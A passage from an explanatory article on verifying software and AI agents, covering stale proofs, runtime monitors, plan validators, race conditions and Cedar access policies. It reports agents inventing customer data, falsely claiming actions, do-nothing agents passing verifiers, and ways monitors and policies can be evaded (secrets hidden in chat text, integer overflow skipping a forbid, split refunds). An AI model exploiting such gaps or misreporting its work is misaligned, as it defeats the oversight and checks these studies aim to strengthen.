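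This is a single repair, and Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops SPARK's tools. The code already contained much of the reasoning. But the result is plausible, because the prover shows the agent exactly which checks fail and tests every attempted repair.

The prover would also accept a repair that weakened a contract. Ochem's post doesn't mention comparing the old contracts with the new ones, although the changes are public, so anyone can compare them. After a repair like this one, the executable code and the contracts should be unchanged, and the agent should have added no unproved assumptions. A clause-by-clause comparison like the one in Ma and colleagues' audit could check this automatically.

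Proof assistants have the same problem. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reports that its tools could not at first be combined in one project because each required a different version of Lean. The maintainers eventually settled on Lean 4.26.0 for hax and 4.28.0 for Aeneas.

Keeping every tool at a fixed version this way lets old proofs keep passing but also preserves old bugs. Both versions predate the summer 2026 releases that repaired Lean's kernel, so a project that stayed on them would not get the repairs. A team can avoid this problem by using fixed versions for daily work and regularly rerunning its proofs with the newest checker.

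### Proofs that pass but no longer apply

Ochem's proof failed although its claim was true, so the only loss was time. A proof that still passes but whose claim no longer covers the program that runs is more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to check it.

Aeneas could not translate one function in Plonky3, a Rust toolkit for cryptographic proof systems, because the function was written to work with many types of number. Klaus and colleagues therefore wrote a simpler version for one type and proved it correct. They state that the two versions are equivalent. If Plonky3's developers later introduce a bug into the original, the proof about the simpler version will still pass.

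Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) shows that proofs can miss a bug even when they are rerun on the real code after every change. Hax lets a programmer tell F* to assume a condition without proof. In one example, a function prepares a secret key for the signature scheme Ed25519 and should set the key's top bit to 0. It sets the bit to 1 instead, and the next line tells F* to assume that the bit is 0. This assumption contradicts the code, and any condition can be proved from a contradiction, so F* reported that every condition had passed.

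Symbolic Software planted this bug on purpose, but a developer could cause the same problem by accident. The assumption might be true when written and become false years later when someone else edits the line above. CI would rerun the proof, and it would still pass.

The way a program is built can also make a proof inapplicable. When a sum is too large for its variable, a Rust debug build, which developers use for testing, stops the program. A release build, which users normally receive, wraps the number round by default. Hax's translation follows the debug build's behaviour. If F* has proved that the sum is never too large, the two builds behave alike. But if unproved code calls the function with a value that its precondition forbids, the debug build stops while the release build continues with a wrong number.

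These demonstrations use small programs that Symbolic Software wrote, and they don't show a fault in SPQR. Symbolic Software also confirms that hax works as claimed for simpler code, such as arithmetic with explicit bounds and loops that run a fixed number of times. Klaus and colleagues kept their work with hax within those limits.

Sometimes a build passes without checking the proof. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, calls proofs "living artifacts" and writes that any change to Cryspen's code must pass verification again before the company accepts it. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) disputes this for libcrux. By default, the libcrux build accepted the proofs of a list of slow modules without checking them, and no script in the repository turned on the full check.

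One of those modules contained a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit in a single bit. A developer had apparently copied it from a similar lemma about one-bit numbers and forgotten to change the limit. The project's status page still listed the module as fully verified. Symbolic Software quotes the lemma and the build settings from a public repository. These findings are about libcrux, not the proofs that Signal runs on its own code.

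### What to record with a proof

To find out whether a proof is current, a user needs a record of what it was about and how someone checked it. The cases above suggest five entries:

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Hash of the source code or binary | The code has changed since the proof, as Plonky3's original function might |
| Version of the specification | The standard has changed, but the proof is about the old one |
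| Versions of the translator, compiler and prover | The proof passed a checker that had a soundness bug |
| Configuration | The proof is about a debug build or another processor |
| Assumptions, and any proofs accepted without a check | An edit has made an assumption false, or nobody ever ran the proof |

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The file to hash is the one the theorem is about. Google DeepMind's theorem is about machine instructions, so its record needs a hash of the binary. The F* proofs for SPQR are about source code, which different compilers or settings can turn into different binaries. Their record therefore needs the build details and a hash of the source, and users still have to trust the compiler.

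When a hash changes, someone should run the proof again. The claim may still be true, since even editing a comment changes the hash. If the proof is about a handwritten model or a simplified copy of the code, someone must also compare that model or copy with the new code, because rerunning the proof alone wouldn't show whether they still match.

Recording an assumption lets people test it, though it doesn't make the assumption true. Ochem points out that SPARK can run the assertions from a proof as ordinary checks during testing. A check like this would have exposed the false assumption in the Ed25519 demonstration the first time the function ran.

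The seL4 project publishes a list of the kernel configurations that its proofs cover. The guarantees differ by configuration, since only some have a verified binary. A build with a configuration not on the list may use nearly all the same source files, but the proofs don't cover it.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps such records in machine-readable form, according to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*. It also checks its proofs automatically on every code change. Kobeissi found the same types of gap in AWS's verified cryptography as in libcrux, but considerable differences in how the two projects manage them. A release script could use a machine-readable record to withhold the "verified" label from a program whenever an entry doesn't match.

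### Checking a model against the running app

A hash can't show whether a handwritten model fits a program, because no tool produced one from the other. *From Specs to Apps* (Said, Naska and colleagues, 2026) tested the fit by observing Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web as they ran.

For Signal, researchers added logging to the cryptographic library and the network code to record each function call, its inputs and its return value. WhatsApp's source code isn't public, so they used the browser's developer tools to intercept the same kinds of call. A monitor called SpecMon then compared the log with a model, a set of rules about what the app may do next. SpecMon reports a violation if no rule allows an entry. Tamarin uses the same rule language, so a closely related version of the model can also be used to prove security properties.

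One early violation came from a mistake in the model. Signal Desktop updates its keys once before it encrypts the first message of a conversation. The team's first model, adapted from earlier research, left out this step, so SpecMon rejected the log. A violation shows only that the app and the model differ, and someone has to read the protocol's specification to find out which is wrong.

With the corrected models, SpecMon accepted all the test logs, including one from Signal with 995 send and receive events. The comparison also showed that WhatsApp Web sends read receipts outside the ratchet, while Signal sends them through it. Signal therefore mixes in fresh secrets more often and might recover sooner after an attacker copies its keys. Said and colleagues found no attack based on this difference and did not conclude that WhatsApp is less secure in practice.

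They also confirmed that the November 2025 version of WhatsApp Web they tested had no post-quantum handshake, so Google DeepMind's theorem about that handshake could not apply to it.

The team introduced faults to find out what the monitor would miss. SpecMon detected when either app skipped a signature check and when Signal Desktop reused a key that should have been new. It also detected when the app sent a secret in an extra message or field. But when the app put the secret in the text of a chat message, SpecMon accepted it as ordinary content. The method is therefore suitable for finding mistakes, but a malicious app could evade it.

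Monitoring covers only what the app does while the monitor is running. It depends on complete logs and can't detect leaks through timing. For each message, logging and monitoring added about 0.3 milliseconds to the 2.8 that Signal Desktop normally needs to prepare it, which is little enough to run the monitor in CI, as Said and colleagues suggest. That would be useful because their results also go out of date. They tested a Signal Desktop version from April 2026, and whenever WhatsApp renames its internal functions, someone has to find them again before monitoring can resume.

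Tamarin analyses a simplified version of the model that SpecMon uses, and the team justifies most of the simplifications only informally. Using the simplified model, they proved that the handshake authenticates the two parties and keeps their first shared key secret, except when an attacker has already obtained certain keys. They also reproduced a known limit on recovery after key theft. A thief who has copied a user's long-term identity key can open a second session alongside the first, so the conversation may remain exposed even after the original session recovers.

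The monitored model covers the handshake, the older Double Ratchet and the feature that hides the sender's identity from the server. It doesn't cover SPQR, so people still have to compare SPQR's ProVerif models with its Rust code by reading both.

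## Checking an AI agent's plan before it acts

An AI agent's plan is the sequence of actions it intends to take to reach a goal. For example, it might plan to look up an order, pay a refund and write to the customer. Some of those actions can't be undone, so it is useful to find a faulty plan before the agent starts. A proof about code stays valid until someone changes the code or the tools, but a plan can go out of date within seconds because it depends on facts that other people and agents keep changing.

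### Stepping through a plan

Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, describe each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan validator is a program that starts from a description of the current state and goes through the plan's actions in order. It checks each action's preconditions, then applies its effects to get the next state. The plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the validator reaches it and the goal holds at the end.

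Suppose the shop's customer should get a refund of 60 on the order of 100 and a message confirming it. T is again the total refunded so far, starting at 0.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer's identity | none | identity verified | T = 0, identity verified |
| Refund 60 | identity verified, T + 60 ≤ 100 | T rises by 60 | T = 60, identity verified |
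| Send a confirmation | T ≥ 60 | customer informed | T = 60, identity verified, customer informed |

This plan is valid. If the agent swaps the first two actions, the validator stops at the refund, because nobody has verified the customer's identity yet. If the agent adds a second refund of 60, the validator stops there, because 60 + 60 is more than 100. The check takes a single pass through the plan, no matter how hard the plan was to find.

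The result is only as reliable as the description of the actions. Suppose the description omits the fact that a refund raises T. A plan with two refunds of 60 then passes, because T is still 0 before the second one. The validator applied the description correctly, but the customer gets 120. The description can also omit an effect that nobody at the shop knows about. If the payment company closes an order after its first refund, a later action that needs an open order will fail, even though the plan passed the check.

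Writing these descriptions takes skill, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites Planetarium, a benchmark in which models turn plain English into problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, the field's usual notation. GPT-4o's output was well formed 96.1% of the time but described the intended problem only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do much better, but the same pattern appeared in SysMoBench, where models wrote TLA+ with near-perfect syntax and frequent errors of meaning.

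### From whole plans to single actions

PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark, showed that early language models failed even simple planning tasks. One response was to pair the model with a validator. The model proposes a plan, the validator reports the first precondition that fails, and the model tries again. If the validator is sound and the description of the actions is accurate, the validator won't accept an invalid plan, however often the model proposes one.

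Later work has given the language model a larger role. In a 2025 experiment described by Dantas and colleagues, GPT-5 translated plans into formal models for a model checker. The resulting verdicts on whether a plan met its requirements scored 96.3% on F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed errors. Nobody verified that the formal models were correct.

Most agents in use today never write out a complete plan that a validator could check. They choose an action, read the result and then choose the next. Even where a full plan exists, the formally checked systems in the survey handle only 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task may need hundreds.

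Many developers therefore use a runtime monitor, a program that checks each action just before the agent carries it out. But a monitor can't check actions the agent hasn't chosen yet. Say a customer wants to exchange a coat for a larger one, and the agent first cancels the old order. The monitor allows the cancellation because it breaks no rules, but the agent then discovers that the larger coat is out of stock. A validator with the full plan and the stock list would have rejected the plan before the cancellation.

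The survey's examples show what each approach can do:

- AgentProof checks an agent's workflow graph, a fixed diagram of the steps it may take, before anyone runs it. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.
- AgentSpec applies written rules to each action as it comes. It prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and needed only milliseconds per rule.
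- ProbGuard estimates from past runs how likely a violation is to follow. In driving tests it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms.
- VeriGuard proves a policy correct in advance and then uses it as the monitor.

Dantas and colleagues recommend runtime monitoring for agents that decide as they go. They conclude that no existing approach is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to what people meant and able to preserve the agent's usefulness. Their recommendation is sensible, but runtime monitoring can be combined with the older method of checking a plan before execution. Developers could require an agent to write out the part of its plan that begins with an irreversible action, and a validator could check that part. Dantas and colleagues call this kind of partial verification promising, though nobody has demonstrated it at scale.

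The evidence for all these systems is thin. The survey grades nine main claims from the literature and gives seven of them its lowest rating for certainty, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting. Only one reviewer selected the survey's original studies, and a later check found ten relevant studies that the original search had missed.

### What the "verifier tax" study measured

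One of those seven claims has become the best-known argument against relying on monitors. In the study behind it, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. The survey calls this the field's most consequential finding from a single study.

The study is by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The agent has tools for reading and changing the company's records, and a written policy to follow. It completes a task if the records at the end match a target. The team ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each, with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three set-ups:

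- The agent acts directly, with no check.
- The model first plans, then proposes an action, and then reviews the proposal as a "verifier" with some general instructions.
- The verifier also receives the company's policy rules.

There were 2,970 runs in total. The same language model plays every role, so the verifier is a prompted model, not a formal checker. When it rejects an action, the agent may revise it. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal goes through anyway, which happened in only 28 runs.

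A separate program then searched the logs for violations. It counted a run as unsafe if the agent changed records before verifying the customer's identity, made an irreversible change without the customer's explicit consent, or used made-up data such as an invented customer number. The table compares the first set-up with the third:

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed, policy verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, policy verifier |
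|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The study shows that adding this verifier hardly helped. The share of tasks completed safely (SSR) was already close to zero without any verifier, and the verifier didn't lower it in any row. The figures therefore don't support the survey's summary that "Enforcement reduces SSR".

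The 94% figure (94.1% before rounding) is for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, of which the agent safely completed 0.6%. What the verifier was set up to check seems to explain the apparent contradiction between these numbers. In 93.7% of that model's retail runs, the agent used made-up data. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search returned an account, and the agent completed the task.

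According to the survey, the monitor blocks such inventions and the agent keeps trying new ones. The verifier's prompt, which Sah and colleagues print in full, suggests a simpler explanation. It requires the verifier to approve every tool that searches for data, including the one that finds a customer by name. This is understandable, since an agent can't verify a customer without looking for the account, but it means that the search for John Doe would have passed even with the verifier switched on. The program that audited the logs counted that search as a violation. If this explanation is right, the verifier enforced its rules well, but the rules omitted the most important violation. That is a failure of specification fidelity, and a formal checker given the same rules would have had it too.

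Sah and colleagues put more weight on a second explanation, that agents can't find a safe alternative once the verifier has blocked them. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. GPT-OSS-20B's zero recovery rate after safety rejections on retail tasks is based on only three rejections. Across both set-ups with a verifier, agents completed 18.7% of tasks with a rejection but no technical error, compared with 21.3% of tasks with neither. The runs with rejections may have been harder to begin with, but such a small difference doesn't suggest that being blocked usually causes an agent to fail the task.

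The audit may also have been stricter than the researchers intended. Their example of a successful recovery comes from a run of GPT-OSS-20B with the policy verifier on an airline task, yet they report no safe completions for that combination. In the example, a customer wants a full refund on a flight supposedly booked ten hours earlier. The agent looks up the booking, which is more than a day old, but starts to process the refund anyway. The verifier stops the refund, and the agent explains the policy and hands the case to a person.

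The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. The set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the agent alone. Some of the extra tokens went to the planning step, which the agent alone doesn't have, so verification accounts for only part of the increase.

Other work suggests that blocking actions need not reduce task completion. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small Python checks on an agent's requests and on the database. In that study, the checks improved both safety and task success, because some forbidden actions would have corrupted the records and made the task impossible. The survey also describes Agent-C, which uses an SMT solver while the model is writing its request to steer it towards one that the rules permit. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its share of completed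 tasks rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Both systems use fixed rules, whereas Sah and colleagues used a language model's judgement, and Agent-C also supplies alternatives to requests it blocks.

Sah and colleagues propose a fixed rule for catching invented data. A program would reject any identifier that had not appeared earlier in the session, so "John Doe" would fail unless the customer had given that name or a tool had returned it. They haven't tested the rule yet. It is promising because applying it requires no judgement, but it would not stop an agent from using a genuine identifier that belongs to someone else.

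### A refund based on old information

All these checks assume that the facts they use are still true when the agent acts. In the shop, two agents can break that assumption:

- At 10:00 the first agent reads that nothing has been refunded on the order of 100.
- At 10:01 a second agent refunds 60.
- At 10:02 the first agent refunds 60.

The first agent's plan was valid at 10:00, and a validator would have confirmed it. A monitor at 10:02 would also approve the refund if it relied on the total that the agent had read, so the shop would still pay 120. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The inductive proof for the repaired refund function doesn't rule it out, because that proof treated comparing the total with the price and paying the money as one step, whereas here someone else can act between the two.

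Database programmers have long had two remedies. The first is a version number, which the database increases whenever a record changes. At 10:00 the agent reads "total 0, version 7". At 10:02 it requests the refund only if the record is still at version 7. The second agent's refund has moved the record to version 8, so the database rejects the request. The first agent has to read the record again, and now finds a total of 60 and can offer at most 40.

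The second remedy is to make the check and the update a single operation that the database never interrupts:

```
if total + 60 <= 100:
    total := total + 60
else:
    refuse
```

At 10:02 the database computes 60 + 60 = 120 and rejects the refund, whatever the agent read two minutes earlier. When the condition is simple, checking it directly is often better than comparing version numbers, because it tests exactly what matters. A version number also changes when somebody corrects the delivery address, and the database then rejects a harmless refund. But a version number can protect decisions that no short formula can express, such as a judgement based on the customer's whole correspondence, provided that the correspondence is part of the record.

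Neither remedy covers the payment itself if an outside company makes it. The shop can add the 60 to the total in one operation before asking the company to pay. If the agent crashes between these two steps, the customer is still owed 60, which is easier to correct than an overpayment.

### How long the gap is

Agents built on language models are especially prone to this error, because the model has to read one result and write its next request before the agent can act again. In *Mind the Gap*, the first study of the problem in such agents, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) took 66 tasks from an existing benchmark, covering banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Each task needed at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that in 56 of the tasks, a later call relied on information that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since.

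Those 56 tasks were exposed to the error, but nobody changed the data during a run to find out how often an agent would act wrongly. Actual damage may be less common than the number of exposed tasks suggests, because in many offices a calendar entry will stay the same for two seconds.

With GPT-4o in the Slack tasks, the average gap between the two calls was 1.70 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong merged such pairs into one tool, so the model no longer had to run between them, and the gap fell to 0.07 seconds. If other changes arrive at random, the chance that one falls into the gap is roughly proportional to its length, so merging makes an accident about 24 times less likely. An attacker who can choose the moment or keep trying is more likely to hit the remaining 0.07 seconds than a random change is. Only a version number or an indivisible operation in the database itself closes the gap completely.

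The other two defences did little. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced exposed plans from 55 to 53. An automatic detector that used descriptions of the tools found 25% of the exposed tasks when given the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% when given the agent's own plans. Merging tools depends on the detector to find risky pairs, so in practice most of those pairs would stay separate.

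Agents that use a web browser have the same problem, because a page can change after the agent has decided where to click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a follow-up study found this error to be common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites. The remedies are harder to apply in a browser because the website belongs to someone else and may not offer version numbers or a combined operation. If it offers neither, the agent can only read the page again immediately before it clicks, which reduces the time in which the page can change but doesn't eliminate it.

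Human approval lengthens the gap between checking a plan and carrying it out. If an agent prepares a refund at 10:00 and a manager approves it after lunch, the manager is relying on facts that are hours old. Even if the manager's judgement is sound, the database still has to check the total when the money goes out.

### Evidence that an action took place

The last action in the refund plan, sending the confirmation, requires that the refund has gone through, but an agent may falsely report that it has. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for checks that run after an agent has finished. Veritas is a set of instructions and reference material that a coding agent uses to write a verifier for a task before anyone has attempted it. The verifier later decides whether an attempt succeeded. Developers need these verdicts to train and improve agents, but most everyday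 tasks come without a verifier.

Veritas first lists the evidence that the verifier will have, such as the conversation and the database before and after the run. It then ranks this evidence. If comparing the two database states can settle whether a requirement was met, the verifier must accept that result even if the conversation contradicts it. The verifier consults the conversation only for things that leave no trace in the database, such as whether the agent explained a refusal. The conversation ranks lower because it is the easiest evidence to fake, since an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. If no listed evidence can settle a requirement, the verifier must leave it unchecked and not make up a substitute test.

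In one test case, from τ²-bench, a bank customer asks about a rebate on her card, and the agent has to verify her identity before it helps her. Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and deleted the call that records the verification. In the altered conversation, the agent still asks for her details and she still gives her date of birth. A coding agent without Veritas's additions wrote a verifier that accepted the altered run because the date of birth appeared in the conversation. The verifier written with Veritas rejected it because the database contained no new verification record. The benchmark's official verifier also rejected it.

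The example also shows a limit of the rule. The agent creates the record that it verified the customer, so it could create one without ever asking for the customer's details. A database entry is strong evidence of an action if it results from the action itself, as a changed seat on a flight does, but much weaker evidence if it is only the agent's note that it acted.

On 58 τ²-bench tasks, agreement between Veritas's verifiers and the official verdicts scored 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best of seven rivals using the same model scored 0.73. This lead is weak evidence that Veritas is better, because two identical runs of that rival differed by 0.08 and the team had used these tasks while designing Veritas. Removing the list of evidence and its order of precedence lowered Veritas's score to 0.73, while removing the general advice on writing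 verifiers lowered it to 0.25. The rule about evidence is well argued and helped in the bank case, but it contributed only modestly to the score on these tasks.

Veritas's verifiers also often reject correct work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out by typed commands, they accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions. A monitor that rejected correct work that often would be unusable, though in training an agent such rejections may do less harm than accepting bad work.

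The official verifiers tend to err in the other direction, by accepting incorrect solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested the verifiers for 146 τ²-bench tasks with deliberately altered solutions. On 33 tasks, the verifier accepted at least one solution with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. On another 24, all airline tasks, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, and an agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of them. Comparing database states can't distinguish a proper refusal from no response, so a verifier for such tasks must also examine the conversation.

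For the shop, the best evidence of a refund is the payment company's record. The shop's own total is unreliable because, under the safer order of operations, it rises to 60 before the refund is paid. If the agent crashes at that point, a check of the shop's database would confirm a refund that the customer never received.

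## Whether a correct action is also a permitted one

Suppose the shop's agent is about to refund 60 on the order of 100. The shop has not refunded any of this order before, the agent read the total a moment ago, and the payment company's record will show that the money went out. If the agent works for a clerk, and the shop's owner lets clerks refund at most 50, the payment is unauthorised even though the amount is correct. The same is true if the agent works for a manager, who has no such limit, but took the instruction from a customer's email without the manager's knowledge.

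In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No proof about the agent's code could have shown whether anyone had given it permission.

### Safe code and permitted requests

Computer scientists were already treating correctness and permission as separate questions in the 1990s. In 1997 George Necula described proof-carrying code, a way to run a program from a stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may use only its own memory. The stranger sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the owner's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the owner doesn't have to trust the stranger or even know who they are.

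Two years later Andrew Appel and Edward Felten applied the idea to requests, under the name proof-carrying authentication. Someone who wants a server to do something sends a proof that the server should permit it, and the proof starts from digitally signed statements. In the shop it might go like this:

1. The owner has signed "the clerk may refund up to 50".
2. The clerk has signed "refund 40 on order 17".
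3. 40 is at most 50.
4. The owner therefore permits a refund of 40 on order 17.

With a refund of 60, line 3 would be false and the clerk could not complete the proof.

In both schemes, a small program checks a proof that someone else had to find, but the proofs start from different facts. Necula's start from what machine instructions do, and Appel and Felten's start from what people have signed. A program that never strays outside its memory can still let a clerk pay a customer an amount that only a manager may approve. A properly signed request may also be carried out by a faulty program, such as the refund function.

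Appel and Felten left it to the requester to find a proof, because no program can always decide whether a proof exists in a logic as expressive as theirs. A server that must decide by itself needs a less expressive language.

### A refund policy in Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's language for access rules. According to *Cedar* (2024), the paper that presents its design, developers write their rules as Cedar policies instead of embedding them in the application's code, and the language is restricted enough for a solver to analyse those policies.

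The application sends each request to Cedar's engine, which answers Allow or Deny. As Cedar's documentation explains, a request has four parts: who is asking (the principal), what they want to do (the action), what they want to do it to (the resource), and any further details (the context). The clerk's agent, signed in as the clerk, would ask whether the clerk may refund order 17, with an amount of 60 as context. The shop's rules could look like this:

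```
// 1. Clerks may refund up to 50.
permit (principal in Role::"clerk",
        action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 50 };

// 2. Managers may refund any amount.
permit (principal in Role::"manager",
        action == Action::"refund", resource);

// 3. Nobody may refund more than the price.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 0 ||
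       resource.refunded + context.amount > resource.price };
```

For an order priced at 100 with no earlier refunds, the engine decides as follows:

| Request | Policies it satisfies | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk refunds 40 | 1 | Allow |
| Clerk refunds 60 | none | Deny |
| Manager refunds 60 | 2 | Allow |
| Manager refunds 120 | 2 and 3 | Deny |

No policy forbids or permits the clerk's refund of 60, so the engine denies it by default. The manager's refund of 120 matches both a permit and a forbid, and the engine denies it because a forbid always overrides a permit. The owner can therefore rely on policy 3 without reading every permit added later.

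There is an exception. If the engine hits an error while evaluating a policy, it skips that policy. Say the shop has already refunded 60 on the order, and the manager's agent asks for 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest number Cedar can represent. The sum in policy 3 is too large, so evaluating it gives an error. The engine skips the forbid, finds that policy 2 permits the refund, and answers Allow. (As in the Java version of the refund function, the cure is to subtract instead: `context.amount > resource.price - resource.refunded`.)

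Cedar's designers chose this behaviour over denying every request when any policy fails, because under that rule one faulty policy added to a hundred good ones could halt an application. The engine reports errors along with its decision, so an application that pays out money can refuse any request that produces an error, but only if someone writes the code to check for them.

### What Amazon proved about the engine

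Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, list seven properties that they proved about a model of Cedar in Lean. The theorem about forbids reads, in words:

> For every set of policies, every request and all stored data: if the request satisfies some forbid policy, the engine returns Deny.

Two more theorems cover default denial. The engine denies any request that satisfies no permit, and it allows a request only if some permit was satisfied. The order of the policies does not affect the decision. If the engine consults only the policies relevant to a request, it reaches the same decision as if it had consulted them all. The validator checks policies against a description of the application's data. If it accepts a policy, evaluating that policy never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number. Every function in the model terminates.

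The theorems guard against wrongly letting someone in, which is the more dangerous mistake, but an engine that denied every request would satisfy all seven. The assurance that the engine allows what it should comes from the model itself. Its final decision takes only a few lines of Lean, which a person can read to confirm that it allows a request if some permit is satisfied and no forbid is.

The theorem about the validator is also narrower than the claim on Cedar's security page that validated policies don't result in run-time errors on data of the right form. The theorem covers type errors, and *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) lists arithmetic overflow as a separate source of error. The validator would accept policy 3 as written above.

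Amazon runs a Rust program rather than the Lean model. Disselkoen and colleagues considered compiling the model to C and running that, which is roughly how Morrison's compression library runs. They decided against it because few programmers know Lean and because tracing a fault might mean reading generated C code. They also judged that the tools for proving Rust code directly weren't yet good enough. So they test the Rust code against the model, running each test on generated inputs for six hours a day. Testing found 21 bugs. In one, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the model didn't, an ambiguity much like the one that caused an error in drat-trim.

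The team also published a list of bugs that testing missed. The Rust code implemented the `in` operator incorrectly, and the tests never generated an input that exposed it. Policies 1 and 2 use this operator to determine who is a clerk or a manager, so a fault could give someone the wrong permissions. The developers fixed the bug. They also found that their test inputs were often too simple. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

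AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and tests are all up to date, according to its *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. This is a good way to keep the evidence current, at least for the engine.

The theorems hold for every set of policies, so they don't show that any particular set is good. A policy that permits everyone to do everything is valid Cedar, and the engine would apply it correctly. According to Cedar's security page, users are responsible for writing the right policies.

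### Comparing policies with each other

Users can get some help from five analyses Torlak describes, which use an SMT solver to answer questions about all possible requests at once. Two check whether a set of policies denies every request or allows every request. The other three compare two sets to check whether one allows everything the other does, whether both allow exactly the same requests, or whether they have no allowed request in common.

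Suppose a developer tidies up the shop's policies and accidentally types 500 for the clerk's limit of 50. The analysis would report that the old and new sets differ and give an example, perhaps a clerk's refund of 70 on an order of 100, even if no test had tried that amount. But if the owner had originally said 15 and the developer had heard 50, both sets would contain the same mistake and the analysis would find no difference.

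Torlak proved in Lean that the analyses never miss a difference and never report a false one, provided the solver is correct. The five proofs took one working day, in addition to about 660 hours spent building the framework they share. If the solver wrongly returned "unsatisfiable", the analysis would treat two different policy sets as equal. Certificates like Philipp's would address this problem.

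A demonstration tool built on the analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications. Most were policies that had no effect because of another policy. Such a policy is harmless in itself but suggests that its author misunderstood how the rules combine. Cedar's developers publish these examples, so less experienced authors probably make such mistakes at least as often.

### Rules for agents, drafted from English

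AWS sells a version of this for AI agents, announced in March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The engine checks each tool call at a gateway before the call reaches the tool. The check happens outside the model, so text that persuades the model to attempt a refund doesn't change the rule. The policy covers only calls that pass through the gateway, so it has no effect if the agent can log in to the payment company's website with a password.

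Customers can write their rules in English, and the service turns them into Cedar. The guide, AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, happens to use a refund as its example. It allows a user called "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500, and the resulting policy contains the condition `context.input.amount < 500`. As a translation this is faithful. As a rule for a shop it has several gaps:

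- It allows a refund of −20.
- It ignores the price of the order.
- It allows any number of refunds of 499.
- The dollar sign has gone, so if the tool counts in cents, the limit is $5.

The policy also identifies the agent by its username. Cedar's security page advises against this, because a new employee who is given a former employee's username may inherit that person's permissions. Presumably AWS kept its example short for beginners, and the refund tool could check the price itself. But every gap except the missing currency was already in the English sentence, so even a perfect translation would have reproduced those gaps.

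The guide warns against vague wording such as "when the amount is reasonable" and against "A or B and C", which can be read two ways. It leaves customers to check that the generated policy is the right one, and gives no figure for how often it is. This check matters because models that translate English into specifications make mistakes even on well-defined contest problems. AWS offers a sensible way to do part of it. A customer can have the engine only log its decisions at first, to see what a policy would have blocked. Real requests make good tests, but they rarely include new kinds of attack.

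### Two refunds of 30

After the engine denies a refund of 60, the clerk's agent could try two refunds of 30. Policy 1 allows both because the engine checks one request at a time and each is under 50.

It is unclear whether this breaks the owner's rule, because "up to 50" could mean per refund or per order. If the owner meant per order, the shop can change the condition in policy 1 to `resource.refunded + context.amount <= 50`. The engine then relies on the shop for the current total, and an out-of-date total would let the second refund through.

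In the summer of 2026 AWS released another remedy, a language called Dogwood that extends Cedar with rules about what an agent has already done. A rule can require an earlier approval or limit a running total. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a pitfall that AWS itself points out. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 and requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word makes the rule add up requested transfers instead, and it then denies the third, which would bring the total to $6,000.

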